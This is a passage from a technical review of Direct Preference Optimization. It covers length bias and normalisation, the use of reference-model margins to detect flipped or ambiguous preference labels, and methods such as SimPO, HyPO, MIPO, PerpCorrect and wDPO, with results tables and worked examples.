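The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin. Normalisation matters much more without a reference model, because a long text almost always has a lower summed log-probability than a short one. If the chosen response is longer, a loss based on the sums can rank it first only by inflating its probability. Meng and colleagues confirmed this by removing the normalisation for Mistral 7B. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model began to write long, repetitive text.

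DPO suffers less from this problem because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which also falls with length. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability per token. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for ordinary SimPO. These correlations are a poor guide to how long the models' responses are, since DPO's were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. The experiment removed normalisation only from SimPO, which has no reference model, so it doesn't establish that DPO needs normalisation.

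Lu and colleagues compared these remedies by training two models on UltraFeedback. The table gives the average length of responses to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, in tokens, and the length-controlled win rate:

| Method | Tülu 2 13B, length | Tülu 2 13B, win rate | Llama 3 8B Instruct, length | Llama 3 8B Instruct, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 262 | 10.0% | 421 | 22.9% |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 422 | 23.2% |
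| Length penalty | 250 | 13.4% | 377 | 27.4% |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8% | 375 | 31.3% |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 375 | 32.0% |

DPO made Tülu's responses 42% longer but left Llama's length unchanged. Lu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 Instruct's length didn't change because the model had already gone through preference training. SamPO had the highest win rate for both models, although its Tülu responses were still 29% longer than the starting model's. A version that averages over tokens and then multiplies by the mean length of the pair had a 14.5% win rate for Tülu, so sampling worked better than averaging in this test.

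SimPO may have scored low with Tülu because of its settings. The researchers kept nearly all settings the same across methods, whereas Meng and colleagues found that each method needs careful tuning. SimPO also overcorrected for length on HH-RLHF, where Pythia 2.8B's responses averaged only 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. One response was just "Sure!", where the dataset's response offered to provide links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's responses to the starting model's in 79% of comparisons, so AI judges don't always favor longer responses.

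*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how much the extra part of a longer response counts towards its likelihood. It reports responses 10 to 40% shorter than those from existing methods, with better scores.

### Do the remedies hold up?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) separately tested R-DPO and a length penalty on the reward in DPO repeated over several rounds, with new responses each round. Both reduced length only a little. The paper's own method, which is designed to keep the mix of preferred features stable between rounds, reduced it more. Repeated rounds probably make length bias harder to reduce, because each round's responses come from a model that has already learned some of the bias.

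*BA-DPO* provides the clearest test with real human labels. On MultiPref, DPO made responses 96 tokens longer than the reference model's for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 68 tokens longer for the 8-billion-parameter one. R-DPO removed 77 to 89% of this increase but overcorrected, so that on test pairs where one response was longer, the policy now favoured the shorter one. This is expected from the formula when $\alpha$ exceeds the bias. SamPO's length increase was larger than DPO's, by 38% for the smaller model and 7% for the larger one. This contradicts the earlier results for SamPO, but it is consistent with the distinction between the two sources of bias. If most of the length preference in MultiPref comes from the annotators, a method that changes only the token count in the loss would not remove it.

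The evaluation in *BA-DPO* also shows why judge scores are hard to interpret when response lengths differ. At 8 billion parameters, methods with longer responses scored higher, from 4.9 for the reference model to 6.7 for SamPO. BA-DPO scored 6.1, below DPO's 6.5, but the paper acknowledges that this difference can't be separated from BA-DPO's shorter responses.

Length normalisation has had mixed results. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), whose method gives some tokens more weight than others, reports that adding length normalisation significantly lowered its scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. It notes that normalisation also reduces the effective $\beta$, which may have contributed to the drop.

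*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) compared SimPO with DPO on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained with each method and a reward model judged the responses, SimPO beat DPO on 61.0% of 400 prompts and 58.9% of another 800, with slightly shorter responses. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the two methods were nearly even. On AlpacaEval, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 15.3%, below DPO's 16.4%. These results come from single training runs, and the researchers didn't fully retune the competing methods, but the advantage Meng and colleagues found for SimPO evidently depends on the data and the test.

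### Length and learned uncertainty

Khorasani and colleagues also found that length can distort an estimate of how noisy a preference is. Their method, UNM-DPO, learns a scale $\kappa(x)$ for each prompt $x$, which is meant to be larger where preferences are more uncertain. One version of the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{s - m}{\kappa(x)}\right)$$

where $m$ is a target margin that grows with the strength of preference that raters reported. At the target, the pull on $s$ is $1/(2\kappa)$, so the loss reacts less sharply on a prompt with a large scale. To estimate the scale, the researchers train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and compare their margins on the remaining prompts with the targets.

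They prove that differences in length alone can produce differences in this scale. For example, two prompts could both have responses that average 8 tokens. In every pair, both responses have the same length, and the margin per token is exactly what the target requires for an average pair. For the first prompt, two thirds of pairs have 6-token responses and one third have 12-token responses. For the second, the lengths are 7 and 10 in the same proportions.

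DPO's margin is a sum over tokens, so it is 0.75 or 1.5 times the target at the first prompt, and 0.875 or 1.25 times the target at the second. The margins vary more at the first prompt, so the fitting procedure gives it a larger scale, up to twice that of the second. The model then treats the first prompt as more uncertain, although the two prompts differ only in how much their response lengths vary. If the method divides each log-ratio by its response's length, every margin equals the target and both scales equal 1.

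This distortion is separate from a preference for long responses, since the two responses in each pair are equally long. The proof uses a constructed case, and Khorasani and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the effect is in real data. The proof also requires the per-token margins to match the target exactly, so greater variation in length won't always increase the scale.

Their experiments are at least consistent with it. The table gives win rates against DPO on HelpSteer3 for the 8-billion-parameter model, on the sets of 400 and 800 prompts:

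| Scale | Summed margin | Length-normalised margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 58.1%, 54.8% | 62.0%, 56.6% |
| Learned for each prompt | 59.4%, 55.8% | 68.0%, 65.3% |

Normalisation added 2 to 4 points with a fixed scale and about 9 with a learned one. The learned scale hardly helped until the researchers removed the effect of length from the margins it uses. The responses behind the best result were slightly shorter than DPO's, so longer text doesn't explain it. But normalisation changed the final loss as well as the estimated scale, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the distortion in the proof. The same concern applies to any estimate of uncertainty from summed log-probabilities, including the reference margin.

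## Detecting noise from the reference model's margins before training

DPO needs the log-probabilities of both responses under the reference model, so a developer can compute every reference margin before training and look for suspicious labels with little extra computation. Gao and colleagues concluded that filtering the data was the most effective remedy for noisy preferences, which is a reason to try this. But their filter used the same scores that defined the correct labels, and a reference margin is a much weaker guide to which labels are wrong.

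### The procedure

1. Run the frozen reference model on the prompt followed by each response, and add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens.
2. Subtract the rejected response's total from the chosen response's total to get the raw reference margin. Compute the per-token margin as well.
3. Remove the part of the raw margin that length explains. To do this, fit a line through the origin to all pairs,

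$$m_i = b\,\big(|y_{w,i}| - |y_{l,i}|\big) + e_i$$

where $m_i$ is the raw margin of pair $i$, and keep the remainder $e_i$. The slope $b$ is roughly the average log-probability of a token.

4. Repeat the measurement with reworded prompts. Some rewordings should keep the meaning, and others should add a detail about the person asking. Record how much the margin varies and whether its sign changes.

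The line in step 3 has no intercept because an intercept would absorb the model's average tendency to agree with the labels, which is part of what the developer wants to measure. Step 4 takes the most compute. With five versions of the prompt, each pair needs ten runs of the model instead of two, and a standard deviation estimated from five margins is still uncertain by about a third.

### Four signatures and four pairs

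Each kind of unreliable label has a proposed pattern in the reference model's margins. Pairs with small-margin ambiguity should have margins near zero. Pairs with context-sensitive instability should have margins that vary widely or change sign between contexts, and pairs with sign-flipped labels should have strongly negative margins. Length bias should appear as a slope when the margins of many pairs are plotted against the difference in length between the two responses.

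The table shows the procedure applied to four invented pairs of answers to the egg question, with $b = -1.2$ nats per token. The last two columns give the raw margin after we add to the prompt that the eater likes runny yolks, or that the egg is for a small child.

| Chosen and rejected response | Lengths | Log-probabilities | Raw margin | Per-token margin | Length removed | Runny yolk | Small child |
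|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paraphrases | 100, 100 | −120, −121 | +1 | +0.01 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Six minutes, ten minutes | 50, 50 | −60, −61 | +1 | +0.02 | +1 | +14 | −11 |
| Forty minutes, six minutes | 50, 50 | −90, −60 | −30 | −0.60 | −30 | −34 | −27 |
| Padded recipe, concise recipe | 300, 200 | −360, −240 | −120 | 0 | 0 | −118 | −121 |

The first two pairs look the same under the original prompt and differ only when the context is added. The third pair, whose label is flipped, has a negative margin in every column.

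In the last pair, both responses average −1.2 nats per token, so their wording is equally predictable to the model. The chosen response has 100 more tokens, which gives a raw margin of −120. A developer who sorted the dataset by raw margin would inspect this pair first, ahead of the pair whose label was actually flipped. The difference between the per-token averages is zero, so by that measure the pair looks like a near-tie. The developer couldn't tell from either number that the rater picked the padded recipe because of its length.

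Real margins are harder to interpret than these. If two 50-token recipes are identical except that one wrongly has "forty" where the other has "six", the wrong word's log-probability might be 5 nats lower. A label that prefers the wrong recipe then has a raw margin of −5 but a per-token margin of only −0.1, so a serious error looks almost like a tie. Two equally good replies in different words can also easily differ by 0.1 nats per token, which is a raw margin of 20 nats over 200 tokens.

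No published work seems to have tested the signature for context-sensitive instability on reference margins. A developer would at least need to know how much the margins of stable pairs vary when the prompt changes. Adding a detail to the prompt can also shift a margin through word repetition alone. For example, mentioning runny yolks makes any response containing the word "runny" more probable.

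### Why the slope doesn't reveal biased labels

The signature for length bias has a more basic problem. The least-squares slope through the origin is

$$b = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,\Delta L_i}{\sum_i \Delta L_i^2}, \qquad \Delta L_i = |y_{w,i}| - |y_{l,i}|$$

Swapping the chosen and rejected responses of a pair reverses the sign of both $m_i$ and $\Delta L_i$, so their product doesn't change. The slope is therefore the same whether raters always pick the longer response, always pick the shorter one, or ignore length. It measures how the model's log-probabilities depend on length, which is useful for step 3 but contains no information about the raters.

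To look for length bias in the labels, a developer has to predict the label instead of the margin. With the two responses of each pair in random order as A and B, a suitable regression is

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{A chosen}) = a\,e_{AB} + \lambda\,\big(|A| - |B|\big)$$

where $e_{AB}$ is the length-adjusted margin in favour of A. The coefficient $\lambda$ estimates the length term in the labels, but it still includes any real advantage of longer answers. The margin would have to be a good measure of quality to separate the two.

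The other signatures also depend very little on the label, because swapping the responses changes the sign of a margin but not its size or its spread across prompts. For finding flipped labels, the reference model is therefore equivalent to one additional rater, since the sign of its margin either agrees or disagrees with the label.

### How often the reference model agrees with the labels

Chen and colleagues measured this agreement for 14 open models, from GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter models such as Mistral and Gemma. Some of the models had already gone through preference training. The table gives the lowest and highest share of pairs for which a model found the chosen response more probable:

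| Dataset | Raw margin | Per-token margin |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test pairs | 46–47% | 50–53% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test pairs | 23–25% | 41–45% |
| AlpacaFarm validation, without ties | 39–42% | 50–56% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 66–80% | 57–95% |

The Stanford dataset ranks Reddit comments by their votes, and AlpacaFarm has several human ratings for each pair. Each figure comes from a sample of up to 1,000 pairs, so it's uncertain by at least three percentage points. The per-token results on HH-RLHF are barely distinguishable from guessing. On UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues required a model to put four responses in exactly the right order. The best per-token result was 3.5%, below the 4.2% expected from random ordering.

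Raw margins are less accurate than guessing on three of the datasets, probably because raters often choose the longer response, and extra tokens lower a response's summed log-probability. Larger models help little, with per-token accuracy on HH-RLHF rising only from 49.9% for GPT-2 to 52.9% for Mistral 7B. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several models on the chosen responses, as developers often do before DPO, and found no significant increase in accuracy. This training gives the model no information about how the chosen response compares with the rejected one.

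These figures measure agreement with the recorded labels, some of which are wrong. But random flips alone can't explain such low agreement. For a model that ranked 80% of pairs correctly to agree with only 52% of the labels, 47% of the labels would have to be flipped. Near-ties explain some of the disagreement, because their labels are close to random and no model can predict them reliably.

The fourth dataset is an exception. Thirteen of the 14 models had a per-token accuracy between 81% and 95% on it, so a reference model can be a good rater when the responses differ in the right way.

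*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for raw margins on UltraFeedback, computed with three reference models based on Llama 3 8B. For the model that had already gone through preference training with SimPO, about 45% of the margins were negative, so it agreed with only about 55% of the labels. The pretrained model and the fine-tuned model had negative margins even more often.

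In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the average log-probability per token of chosen and rejected text under another 14 models, including Qwen2 and Gemma 2, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. On HH-RLHF, the chosen text was more probable by an average of 0.11 to 0.20 nats per token. On the Stanford dataset, every model gave the rejected text the higher average probability. These averages include the prompt's tokens as well as the response's, so the differences between them aren't exactly per-token margins, and a mean doesn't show how many pairs a model ranks correctly.

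### What a contradicted label reveals

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, and that the reference model ranks a share $a$ of pairs correctly, independently of the flips. The model contradicts a flipped label when its own ranking is right, and a correct label when its own ranking is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a contradicted label is flipped is

$$P(\text{flipped} \mid \text{contradicted}) = \frac{\varepsilon a}{\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)(1-a)}$$

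With 20% of labels flipped, this gives:

| Accuracy of reference model | Labels it contradicts | Flipped among these | Wrong labels left after deleting these pairs | Wrong labels left after reversing these labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 47% | 23% | 17% | 45% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 3% | 10% |

At 55% accuracy, the contradiction is almost useless for finding flipped labels, because it raises the chance of a flip only from 20% to 23%. Deleting all the contradicted pairs would discard nearly half of the dataset and lower the flip rate by only three points. If the true accuracy were 46%, like that of the raw margins on HH-RLHF, a contradicted label would be slightly less likely than average to be flipped.

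Reversing the contradicted labels is riskier than deleting the pairs. It makes every label match the reference model's ranking, so the new error rate is $1-a$. This improves the data only if the reference model is wrong less often than the labels are, or $a > 1-\varepsilon$. A contradicted label is more likely to be wrong than right under exactly the same condition. With 10% of labels flipped, the model would need an accuracy above 90%.

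The proposed sign of a flipped pair is a strongly negative margin, which should be better evidence than a merely negative one. Suppose the margins of correctly labelled pairs follow a normal distribution, and those of flipped pairs follow its mirror image around zero. A pair whose margin is two standard deviations below zero then has an 88% chance of being flipped if the model's accuracy is 80%, and a 98% chance if it is 90%. At 55% accuracy, the chance is only 29%, because the two distributions almost coincide. A stricter threshold therefore helps when the model is already fairly accurate, but does little when its accuracy is close to chance.

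All these figures assume that the model and the raters err independently. If both favour fluent but false text, the model's margins will match the wrong labels and can't be used to detect them.

### Pairs that DPO rarely corrects

The size of a negative reference margin also indicates how hard the label will be to learn. Yuan and colleagues call a pair with a negative raw margin "pessimistic". By Chen and colleagues' theorem, the policy ranks such a pair in the labelled order only once the pair's loss has fallen to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is the size of the negative margin. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference margin of −20, the loss must fall to 0.13. For the padded egg recipe, which has a margin of −120, it must fall to about 0.000006.

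More labels may not help. DPO's best policy margin is the reference margin plus $\text{logit}(p)/\beta$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference margin of −20, the best policy ranks the pair correctly only if more than 88% of raters agree. If 80% agree, its margin is −6.1, so it still assigns the majority's choice a lower probability than the other response.

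Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, an alternative loss that trains the difference between the policy margin and the reference margin towards a fixed target. If the target is 5 and the reference margin is −20, a perfect fit leaves the policy margin at −15.

A developer can use the theorem to find hard pairs without training a model. Chen and colleagues looked at examples from HH-RLHF and found that the hard pairs were much longer than the easy ones, and that the chosen response in the easy pairs was generally clearly better. A strongly negative raw margin can therefore result from long responses or an ambiguous preference as well as from a flipped label.

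A strongly negative margin can also indicate a good answer that the reference model rarely gives. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) studied reference models that had been distilled, or trained to imitate a larger model. Distillation tends to preserve common responses and lose rare ones. If the chosen response is rare, its probability under the reference model is tiny and the margin is strongly negative, although the label is correct. Cha and Cho describe the gradient on such a pair as vanishing, but at the first step the policy equals the reference model and the pair has the usual weight of one half. The weight becomes small later, before the policy ranks the pair correctly.

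### HyPO

Flip detectors give a pessimistic pair less influence, delete it or reverse its label. HyPO (short for Hybrid-DPO), the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, gives it more influence. They argue that DPO relaxes too early on these pairs, and they call the problem "premature satisfaction". HyPO replaces a negative reference margin with zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

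Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy margin and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference margin. On pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, HyPO is identical to DPO. The table follows the update weight of a pair with a reference margin of −20, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Policy margin | DPO weight | HyPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| −10 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
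| 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| +10 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

When the policy margin has risen to −10, DPO lowers the weight to 0.27 because the margin has improved by 10 nats over the reference model's. HyPO doesn't count this improvement, so its weight is 0.73 because the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

The larger weight helps the policy learn from a correct label, but it amplifies the error if the label is flipped. Suppose the reference model favours the better response by 20 nats. A correct label on this pair starts with a weight of 0.50 and a flipped label with 0.88, so at the first step it takes 1.8 correct labels to offset one flipped label, compared with one under DPO. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO assumes mostly reliable labels and may amplify noise when the reference model ranks a pair correctly and the label does not.

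They tested clipping the reference margin on its own by training Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with both losses and otherwise identical settings. The policy ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly with HyPO and 55.9% with DPO, and HyPO's responses won 55.9% of direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that adds a reference model already trained with SimPO and a constant target margin of 10. In the tests with Llama 3 models, this full version scored 8.9 points higher than DPO on average, and removing both additions lowered its score by 4.2 points, so clipping accounts for about half of the gain.

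These gains suggest that many pessimistic pairs in UltraFeedback have useful labels, and the audit by Djuhera and colleagues supports this. A reward model contradicted at most 30% of the labels in the datasets they examined, while about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs are pessimistic under the best of the three reference models. Even if all the contradicted labels were wrong and belonged to pessimistic pairs, a third of the pessimistic pairs would still have correct labels.

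The argument for HyPO also depends on whether raw margins are the right measure of success. Chen and colleagues consider them more relevant in practice than per-token margins, because a model generates text from its actual probabilities and there is no clear way to sample from length-normalised ones. But a raw margin compares two exact wordings. A long answer can have many more variants than a short one, so a model may often write long answers even though it gives each exact wording a tiny probability. Ranking the padded egg recipe first would require a shift of 120 nats, and it's unclear why that would be desirable even if the label were correct.

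HyPO doesn't normalise margins by length, so it gives this pair a weight of almost 1 at the start of training. If the labels have a length bias, HyPO could strengthen it. The results for Mistral 7B Instruct fit this concern, as the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.4% with DPO to 47.9% with HyPO, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 35.1% to 38.9%. In the other three main settings, the two rates rose by more similar amounts.

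Higher ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee better text either. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but as the policy moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. They also trained models with the reference margin multiplied by a constant between 0 and 2, and the two measures moved together only when the constant was large. HyPO sets this constant to zero for pessimistic pairs and leaves it at one for the rest. It improved both ranking accuracy and win rate in its direct comparison with DPO.

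Whether to strengthen or weaken a pessimistic pair depends on the condition from Bayes' rule. With 20% flips and a reference model that is 55% accurate, 77% of contradicted labels are correct, so strengthening them is usually right. If the model is instead 90% accurate, 69% of contradicted labels are flipped, so weakening them is usually right. A developer can't determine which case applies from the margin alone.

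### MIPO

Jang (2024), in *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)*, had already proposed a similar treatment with per-token margins. Jang chose the average log-likelihood because length distorts the raw one. With $K$ as the per-token reference margin and $f$ as the per-token policy margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[f - \log(1+e^K)\big]\Big)$$

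When $K$ is large, $\log(1+e^K)$ is close to $K$ and the loss resembles length-normalised DPO. When $K$ is very negative, $\log(1+e^K)$ approaches zero and the reference model stops affecting the loss, as in HyPO. Yuan and colleagues also give a smoothed version of HyPO that uses the same function with raw margins.

But per-token margins are usually too small to reach either extreme. For values of $K$ within a few tenths of zero, $\log(1+e^K)$ is approximately $0.69 + K/2$, so MIPO works like SimPO with a per-token target margin of about 0.69 plus half the reference margin. It still trains hardest on the pairs the reference model ranks wrongly. The flipped egg pair, with $K = -0.6$, has to gain 1.04 nats per token before its weight falls to one half, while a pair with $K = +0.6$ has to gain only 0.44. MIPO no longer treats the padded recipe, with $K = 0$, as a special case, which is an advantage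 over raw margins.

In Jang's tests on UltraFeedback, MIPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.1% with DPO to 34.1% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 15.1% to 22.0% for Mistral 7B. On the 20% of evaluation pairs with the lowest per-token margins under the reference model, DPO lowered the average margin further and MIPO raised it. The advantage over SimPO is much less clear. MIPO scored 22.0% against SimPO's 21.4% for Mistral, and 43.6% against 44.7% for Llama on a different preference dataset. Jang took several of the baseline scores from the SimPO paper, so small differences mean little. Like HyPO, MIPO assumes that a low margin means the model needs more training, and makes no allowance for the possibility that the label may be wrong.

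### PerpCorrect

Kong and colleagues tried to make the margin a better detector with PerpCorrect, a method based on perplexity, which is a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. The logarithm of perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token. PerpCorrect subtracts the rejected text's log-perplexity from the chosen text's, so a high value means that the rejected text is more predictable to the model, contrary to the label. This difference is the per-token margin with its sign reversed, except that it also includes the prompt's tokens.

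With an untuned Llama 2 7B, the measure didn't work. On Golden HH, a variant of HH-RLHF in which the researchers had flipped 20% of the labels, the values for flipped and clean pairs formed a single bell curve around zero. PerpCorrect therefore replaces the reference model with a surrogate, a copy of the model that learns from a few trusted labels first:

1. Tune the surrogate with DPO on about 50 pairs whose labels are known to be correct.
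2. Score the whole dataset with the surrogate and fit two normal curves of equal width, one for clean pairs and one for flipped pairs, with their centres at equal distances on either side of zero.
3. Take the pairs with the most extreme scores, reverse the labels of those that appear flipped, and add them all to the surrogate's training data. Repeat this for several rounds, adding more pairs each time.
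4. Choose the round in which the two curves overlap least, and reverse every label whose score is higher than the point where the curves cross.

In one passage and in its printed algorithm, the paper instead reverses the labels below the threshold. This contradicts the paper's definition of the score, so anyone implementing the method should check which side of the threshold has its labels reversed.

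A label at the crossing point is equally likely to be correct or flipped, so reversing only the labels beyond that point works better than reversing every contradicted label. If the centres of the curves lie two standard deviations apart and 20% of labels are flipped, the best threshold is 0.69 standard deviations beyond zero. Using it lowers the share of wrong labels to 11%, compared with 16% when every contradicted label is reversed. For a model with 55% accuracy, the threshold would be 5.5 standard deviations beyond zero, so the rule would reverse almost no labels.

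Kong and colleagues don't report what share of flips PerpCorrect finds or how many correct labels it reverses. Their results are reward accuracies after training on the corrected data:

| Model and dataset | Flipped labels | DPO | rDPO | PerpCorrect with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Golden HH | 10% | 92.5% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, Golden HH | 20% | 82.6% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, Golden HH | 40% | 53.2% | 90.5% | 94.9% |
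| Phi-2, OASST1 | 10% | 66.9% | 64.0% | 71.3% |
| Phi-2, OASST1 | 40% | 52.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |

Phi-2 is a small model from Microsoft, and OASST1 is a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. On both datasets, PerpCorrect with 40% of labels flipped did better than plain DPO with 10% flipped. This suggests that fewer than 10% of the added flips remained after correction. The comparison is rough because the remaining errors probably fall on different pairs than random flips would.

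The advantage over rDPO is small on Golden HH at low flip rates. Compared with rDPO alone, combining the two methods lowered reward accuracy slightly at 10% and 20% flips and raised it by 5.3 points at 40%. Golden HH is also an easy test, which makes the gains on OASST1 more convincing. Reward accuracies above 97% on Golden HH imply that its chosen and rejected responses differ in some way that a model can learn quickly, perhaps from a few dozen examples. Both experiments use random flips, so they provide no evidence about length bias or missing context.

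On Golden HH with 40% flips, reward accuracy rose from 81.4% with 10 trusted pairs to 88.3% with 20, 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200. With the surrogate, the whole process took about 24 hours instead of 12. A developer can estimate the remaining errors from the overlap of the two curves and use the estimate as $\varepsilon$ in cDPO or rDPO, but the estimate depends on the assumption that both curves are normal. *PLC-DPO* (2026) needs no separate surrogate. It sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied using calibrated margins between the policy and the reference model, which are available only once training has begun.

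*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, also lacks direct detection figures. It evaluates each method by the model trained on the cleaned data. Without true labels, it can't measure how many unreliable pairs a method finds or how many good pairs it removes, and it recommends building a dataset in which people have verified some of the labels.

Before relying on any margin, a developer can check 100 random pairs by hand. That is enough to distinguish a reference model with 55% accuracy from one with 80%, and it also gives a rough estimate of the flip rate. With the accuracy and the flip rate, the developer can tell whether a label that contradicts the model's margin is more likely to be wrong than right.

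## Separating kinds of noise by their margins during training

The implicit margin $s$ changes during training, unlike the reference margin. For a flipped label, it tends to fall as the policy learns from other pairs. Several recent methods use this to find flipped labels during training, and some are also designed to find near-ties.

### Why the methods start with plain DPO

At the first step, $s = 0$ for every pair, so the pairs can't be sorted by margin. After a few updates the margins differ, but many correct pairs still have negative margins because the policy has been trained on so little data. The methods therefore begin with a warm-up period of ordinary DPO. The warm-up takes up 7% of training in the default settings of PLC-DPO and 30% for the label correction in wDPO.

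Liu and colleagues, who introduced wDPO in March 2026, tried warm-ups from 0 to 40% of training with Pythia 2.8B. Without a warm-up, the model did clearly worse, and in extreme cases worse than with DPO. They attribute this to the method reversing correct labels. Warm-ups of 10 to 40% all gave similar results. In *PLC-DPO*, removing both the warm-up and a second safeguard, which holds back uncertain corrections, lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 48.9%. In a separate test with a larger model, removing only the warm-up still left the win rate at 57.9%, so the second safeguard may matter more.

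Waiting also allows flipped labels to train the policy. If the model memorises a flipped label, the pair's margin becomes positive and no longer indicates the error.

### How relabelling can confirm a mistake

Suppose a method puts a weight $w$ on the reversed label and $1-w$ on the recorded one. The pull on $s$ is then

$$(1-w)\,\sigma(-s) - w\,\sigma(s) = \sigma(-s) - w$$

The term $\sigma(-s)$ is the probability the policy assigns to the label being wrong. If $w$ equals this probability, the pull is zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair. If $w$ is smaller, the recorded label still pulls the margin up, but more weakly than in DPO. If $w$ is larger, the margin falls further, and the policy assigns an even higher probability to the label being wrong the next time the pair comes up.

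At $s = -1$, DPO pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.73, while full reversal pushes it down with a strength of 0.27. The label can therefore still correct the policy under DPO, but not under full reversal. If the policy learned early in training to favor long responses, a correct label preferring the concise egg recipe may have a negative margin. Reversing that label would reinforce the bias instead of correcting it.

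The methods limit this self-confirmation by capping the corrections, delaying them or applying them only to extreme margins. They also treat $w$ as a constant when computing the gradient. This stops the policy from lowering its loss by changing $w$ within one update, but it doesn't prevent self-confirmation across updates.

### wDPO

wDPO has two steps, one meant for flipped labels and one for ambiguous pairs. The name refers to winsorizing, a statistical technique that pulls extreme values in instead of deleting them.

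The first step computes how much each pair's loss would drop if its two responses traded places. Since the two losses differ by exactly $s$, this gain is simply

$$g_i = -\log\sigma(s_i) + \log\sigma(-s_i) = -s_i$$

Only pairs with negative margins gain from having their labels reversed. wDPO sets negative gains to zero and passes the results to sparsemax, a function that turns scores into shares that add up to 1 and usually gives low scores a share of exactly zero. It multiplies the shares by a total budget for the batch and caps each resulting weight $w_i$ at 1. The average budget per pair, which limits the average weight on reversed labels, is 0.3 in the paper's main text and 0.15 in its appendix. With a batch of 20 and an average budget of 0.15, wDPO can fully reverse at most three labels.

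The budget doesn't depend on how many labels look wrong. Suppose one pair in the batch has a margin of −0.3 and the other 19 have positive margins. The published procedure puts a weight of 1 on the reverse of the first label, although its margin is only slightly negative. It also puts a weight of about 0.1 on the reverse of each of the other 19, although their margins are positive. This happens because sparsemax gives every pair a share whenever the gains in the batch add up to less than 1.

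The second step looks at the 30% of pairs with the highest losses in each batch. If $\tau$ is the loss at which this tail begins, wDPO replaces the loss $\ell_i$ of a pair in the tail with

$$(1-\lambda_i)\,\ell_i + \lambda_i\,\tau$$

With $\tau$ held constant, this multiplies the pair's gradient by $1-\lambda_i$. The cap weight $\lambda_i$ is proportional to how far the loss exceeds $\tau$, up to 1. Total capping increases when more pairs in the batch have low or negative margins. Capping applies from the start of training, without a warm-up.

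### Do ambiguous pairs fill the high-loss tail?

Liu and colleagues argue that flipped labels are rare and that ambiguous pairs make up most of the tail, where their large losses dominate the update. If "ambiguous" means a margin near zero, these pairs would not have large losses, because the DPO loss is large only when the margin is clearly negative. A pair at $s = 0$ has a loss of 0.69 and an update weight of 0.5, the same as at the first step.

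However, wDPO defines the tail by rank, so a pair at $s = 0$ can be in it once most other pairs have larger margins. The table applies the published formulas to an invented batch of 20 pairs, with a swap budget of 0.15:

| Margin | Pairs | Loss | DPO weight | Gradient removed by capping alone | Gradient removed by capping after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 100% | 0% (labels reversed) |
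| 0 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 31% | 100% |
| 1 | 15 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0% | 0% |

On its own, the capping step mainly acts on the two pairs that the policy contradicts. If the first step has already reversed those two labels, their losses become small, and only the three pairs at zero are left in the tail, where they lose their whole gradient. The claim can therefore hold for the pairs that remain after the first step, but not because these pairs have large losses. A pair at $s = 0$ may also be a clear preference that the model hasn't learned yet, and capping then prevents the model from learning it.

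"Ambiguous" can instead mean that the two responses are equally good. Such pairs can have large losses, because a policy often gives equally good responses very different implicit rewards, as in the translation experiment with ties. But the method can't assign a near-tie and a flipped label to different steps if both have the same margin, such as −5.

### Gradient concentration and CompassDPO

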